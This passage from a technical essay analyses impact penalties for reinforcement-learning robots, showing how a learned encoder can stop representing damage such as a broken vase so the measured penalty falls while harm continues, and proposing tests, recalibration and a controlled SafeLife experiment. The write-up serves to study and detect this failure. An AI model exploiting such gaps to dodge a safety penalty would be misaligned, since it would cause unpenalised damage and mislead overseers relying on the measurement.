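The reconstruction error from leaving out a feature depends on how many pixels the feature changes. Suppose a vase takes up 64 pixels of a 64 × 64 image, and breaking it changes each of them by 0.5. If the encoder merges whole and broken vases, and both are equally common, the best reconstruction is halfway between them, which adds about 0.001 to the mean squared error over the whole image. Daylight that switches between two equally common levels 0.1 apart changes every pixel, so leaving it out adds 0.0025. An encoder with room for only one of these features therefore gets a lower error by keeping the daylight.

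Morihira and colleagues tested this weakness by shrinking important objects in simulated control tasks, in one case to a third of the original size. They replaced reconstruction with a loss that trains the agent to predict the image's encoding from its internal state, while keeping the entries of that prediction uncorrelated. Their agent did substantially better than DreamerV3 on these tasks. But the robot needed the small objects to earn its reward, so the reward and value losses also favoured keeping them. Those losses would not favour keeping a vase beside the route, because the reward doesn't depend on it.

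Inverse dynamics seems useful for impact penalties because it trains the encoder by predicting the agent's action from two successive states. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used this loss so that their agent would ignore distractions such as leaves moving in the wind. They point out that the loss doesn't train the encoder to record anything that neither affects the agent nor responds to its actions. With such an encoder, an impact penalty wouldn't count moving shadows against the robot. However, the loss uses only two successive states. Once the vase has been in pieces for several steps, the pieces don't help predict the latest action, so the encoder can record the moment of breaking without recording that the vase is still broken.

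Value prediction has a different problem, because it estimates future reward under the current policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that training a model only on value targets does nothing to keep it accurate once the policy drifts. The encoder can therefore gradually lose the vase entry while the robot takes the detour, because the value predictions no longer use it.

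Designers can add several of these losses together, but even the labelled loss only makes damage recoverable. It doesn't determine how far apart the encodings of a whole and a broken vase lie, because the classifier can amplify a tiny difference. If designers have matched examples s and s*, which differ only in the damage, they can add

max(0, 1 − ‖E(s) − E(s*)‖)²

This loss pushes the two encodings apart when the distance between them is less than 1, and is zero otherwise. It protects the quantity the penalty uses, but only for the kinds of damage in the examples.

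### The policy still chooses the examples

Even with a stop-gradient, the penalty changes the encoder's training data, because a robot that learns to avoid vases collects fewer images of broken ones. Pathak and colleagues' inverse model, for example, trains on transitions the agent collects with its current policy.

Many agents train on a replay buffer, a store of past experience that overwrites its oldest entries. Fujimoto and colleagues list a buffer size of one million steps for two standard agents. If one step in 10,000 shows a broken vase, a batch of 256 steps includes such a step in only about one update in 40. If the robot broke vases only early in training, the buffer contains none of those examples a million steps later.

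With separate losses, the encoder can recover a feature it has lost. Suppose it stops encoding broken vases, so the measured penalty falls and the robot returns to the shortcut. New images of broken vases then enter the buffer. A reconstruction loss can use them to restore the vase entry, and the penalty works again. Under joint training, the penalty's gradient would oppose that recovery. But even with separate losses, the robot has to break more vases before the encoder relearns the feature, and a value loss on task reward may never restore it.

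A simpler remedy is to reserve part of every batch for damaged states that the buffer can't overwrite. If 8 of the 256 examples show damage, every update includes damaged states, however careful the robot has become. In a simulator, designers can create these states instead of waiting for the robot to cause the damage, but they still have to think of each kind of damage in advance.

### When the encoder changes the price of damage

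The vase entry can also shrink or grow for reasons unrelated to the penalty, such as a change in the reconstruction loss. Suppose again that the shortcut is worth 0.2 more than the detour, λ is 1 and the penalty for breaking the vase is w². At w = 0.5 the penalty is 0.25, so the robot takes the detour. If an ordinary update lowers w to 0.4, the penalty falls to 0.16 and the robot takes the shortcut. Designers who see this change may look for a fault in the policy, although it has responded correctly to the smaller penalty.

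The program should encode the current state and the baseline state with the same copy of the encoder, and recompute stored penalties after each encoder update. Otherwise the critic learns from a mixture of old and new penalties. Even with correct penalties, the policy takes time to adjust. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) describes robots that learn their reward function during training. While that function changed quickly, the policy fell behind the best available plan, and it caught up once the function settled.

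Designers can keep a frozen copy of the encoder from before the penalised training as a reference, while the current encoder keeps learning. If the penalty uses the larger of the distances measured by the two encoders, breaking the vase still incurs the original penalty even if the current encoder no longer represents the vase. The penalty can also cover objects that only the current encoder represents. But a harmless change, such as a new shadow, can then be penalised if either encoder represents it.

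They can also recalibrate the penalty after each update. Let D₀ be the average distance between matched whole and broken objects under the original encoder, and Dₖ the average under the current one. The new weight is

λₖ = λ₀ · D₀ / Dₖ

If the average distance falls from 1 to 0.25, λ rises from 1 to 4 and the average penalty for damage stays the same. But if moving a chair still changes the encoding by 0.1, the penalty for moving it rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and the robot may move chairs less often than it should.

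An average can also hide the loss of one feature. If the distances for a broken vase and a broken window both start at 1 and the window's falls to 0.01, the average falls to 0.505, so λ roughly doubles. The penalty is then almost 2 for breaking a vase and about 0.02 for breaking a window. Designers should therefore check each kind of damage separately and reject a new encoder if any distance has fallen too far. In MR.Q, they could do this after each block of encoder updates, before the critic and policy train on the new encodings.

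### Testing for a lost feature

The most direct test compares two simulator states that differ only in whether the vase is broken. Designers encode both states and multiply the distance between the encodings by λ. If the result is smaller than the task reward the robot could gain by breaking the vase, the penalty is too weak to prevent it. The test needs to cover many rooms and many kinds of damage, because an encoder can respond to a vase on a white table but not to the same vase on a dark one.

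Designers can also test whether the encoding still contains information about the damage. They freeze the encoder, train a simple classifier to predict "whole" or "broken" from its output, and measure accuracy in rooms that the classifier hasn't seen. Matched states matter here too, because if most broken vases come from runs in which the robot is near the door, the classifier may learn to detect whether the robot is near the door instead of whether the vase is broken.

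*Dreamer-CDP* (2026) uses a related check on an agent that predicts encodings instead of pixels. It trains a separate decoder to turn the encodings back into images and blocks the decoder's gradient from reaching the encoder. Designers could look for the vase in such images to check whether the encoder kept it. If the gradient weren't blocked, training the decoder would also train the encoder to keep the vase.

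High classifier accuracy does not prove that the penalty works. Suppose the vase entry is 0.05 for a whole vase and 0 for a broken one, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A threshold at 0.025 is 2.5 standard deviations from each value, so the classifier is right about 99.4% of the time. But the squared distance between the two values is about 0.0025, far below the 0.2 that the robot gains by taking the shortcut.

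The penalty can also respond to a change that a linear classifier can't detect. In half of the rooms, the entry might be −0.5 for a whole vase and 0.5 for a broken one, and in the other half the reverse. A linear classifier that sees only this entry then does no better than guessing, but breaking a vase always moves the encoding by 1, which the penalty measures. Designers therefore need both the distance, to check whether the penalty responds, and the classifier, to help tell whether a weak response comes from a small feature or a missing one.

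### Following the penalty and the damage over training

Designers can plot the measured penalty and the actual damage side by side throughout training. If the penalty falls much faster than the damage, either the encoder has changed or the robot has switched to damage that the encoder never showed well. To separate these explanations, they can save runs and encoders from different stages and score every set of runs with every encoder. In an invented example, the robot breaks a vase in 60 of 100 early runs and in 55 of 100 late runs:

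| | Total penalty, early encoder | Total penalty, late encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Early runs | 60 | 6 |
| Late runs | 55 | 5.5 |

The penalty reported during training falls from 60 to 5.5. Comparing values down a column shows that about 8% of this drop came from behaviour, and comparing across a row shows that the rest came from the encoder.

*EfficientTDMPC* used a similar method to examine its planner, scoring the same planned actions with a learned estimate and in the simulator. Plans chosen to maximise a single estimate scored very high on that estimate, but in the simulator they were often worse than the policy's own action. Averaging several estimates brought the learned and simulator scores closer together. These errors were in predicted return, so the experiment supports this way of checking but isn't evidence that an encoder hides damage.

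It also helps to record the size of each loss's gradient on the encoder. *BeJEPA* (2026), which studies a simulated humanoid, does this for one loss that predicts physical changes and another that predicts how behaviour continues. The weighted gradient of the physical loss was typically 2.63 times as large as the other's in the first 5 million steps, but only 0.20 times as large from 30 to 100 million steps. A measurement early in training would therefore have been misleading about the later stages. For an impact penalty, designers could also record whether its gradient opposes that of the loss meant to protect the vase.

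### A controlled comparison

*JEPA for RL* contains part of the necessary experiment. It trains one encoder on its own prediction loss and another on that loss plus the gradients from the actor and critic. The combination did best on the task, although the encoder also learned informative features without those gradients. Researchers could add an impact penalty and count the damage, for example in SafeLife levels where nothing moves by itself. In those levels, the starting state doesn't change if the agent does nothing, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same.

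All the agents should start from the same pretrained encoder and receive the same penalty, λ · ‖E(s) − E(b)‖², with the agent's own cell hidden from the encoder. The policy needs a separate network, as in Turner and colleagues' SafeLife agents, so that freezing the penalty's encoder doesn't make the task harder. The encoder would then train in one of four ways:

| Condition | Encoder during penalised training | Gradient from the penalty |
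|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Fixed | None |
| Separate | Continues on the auxiliary loss | None |
| Joint | Continues on the auxiliary loss | Reaches the encoder |
| Separate, with the joint agent's data | Continues on the auxiliary loss, using observations from a joint run | None |

The fourth condition is necessary because joint training changes the policy, which changes the data. The encoders in the joint and fourth conditions are trained on the same observations, so if the vase entry shrinks only in the joint condition, the penalty's gradient caused the difference. If the entry shrinks equally in both, the data are enough to explain it. The fourth condition tests only the encoder, so it doesn't need its own robot.

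Researchers should compute the external damage score by counting disturbed green cells directly from the board, and should not use it to train the agents, tune λ or choose checkpoints. They would compare all conditions after the same number of steps, because picking the checkpoint with the best penalised return could favour a weak encoder in the separate condition too. They would also repeat the experiment at several values of λ, because a larger λ should protect more cells with a frozen encoder but may protect fewer under joint training.

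Ten runs per condition would be a reasonable start. If the damage varies between runs with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so an effect of less than nine points would be hard to distinguish from chance. The results would be easiest to interpret if researchers compared four measurements with their values at the start of penalised training:

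| Likely explanation | Measured penalty | Actual damage | Distance between matched states | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent became careful | Falls | Falls | Steady | Steady |
| The encoder shrank the feature | Falls | Steady | Falls | Steady |
| The encoder lost the feature | Falls | Steady | Falls | Falls |
| The agent found damage the encoder never showed | Falls | Steady, but of a new kind | Steady for the old kind, small for the new | Often low for the new kind |

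If the joint agents caused no more damage than the separate ones, the policy might have learned to avoid damage before the encoder changed. Researchers could check this by rerunning both conditions with a lower learning rate for the policy. They should also try a stronger auxiliary loss, since the toy model predicts that above a certain strength β, the encoder can no longer lower the penalty enough to make damage worthwhile.
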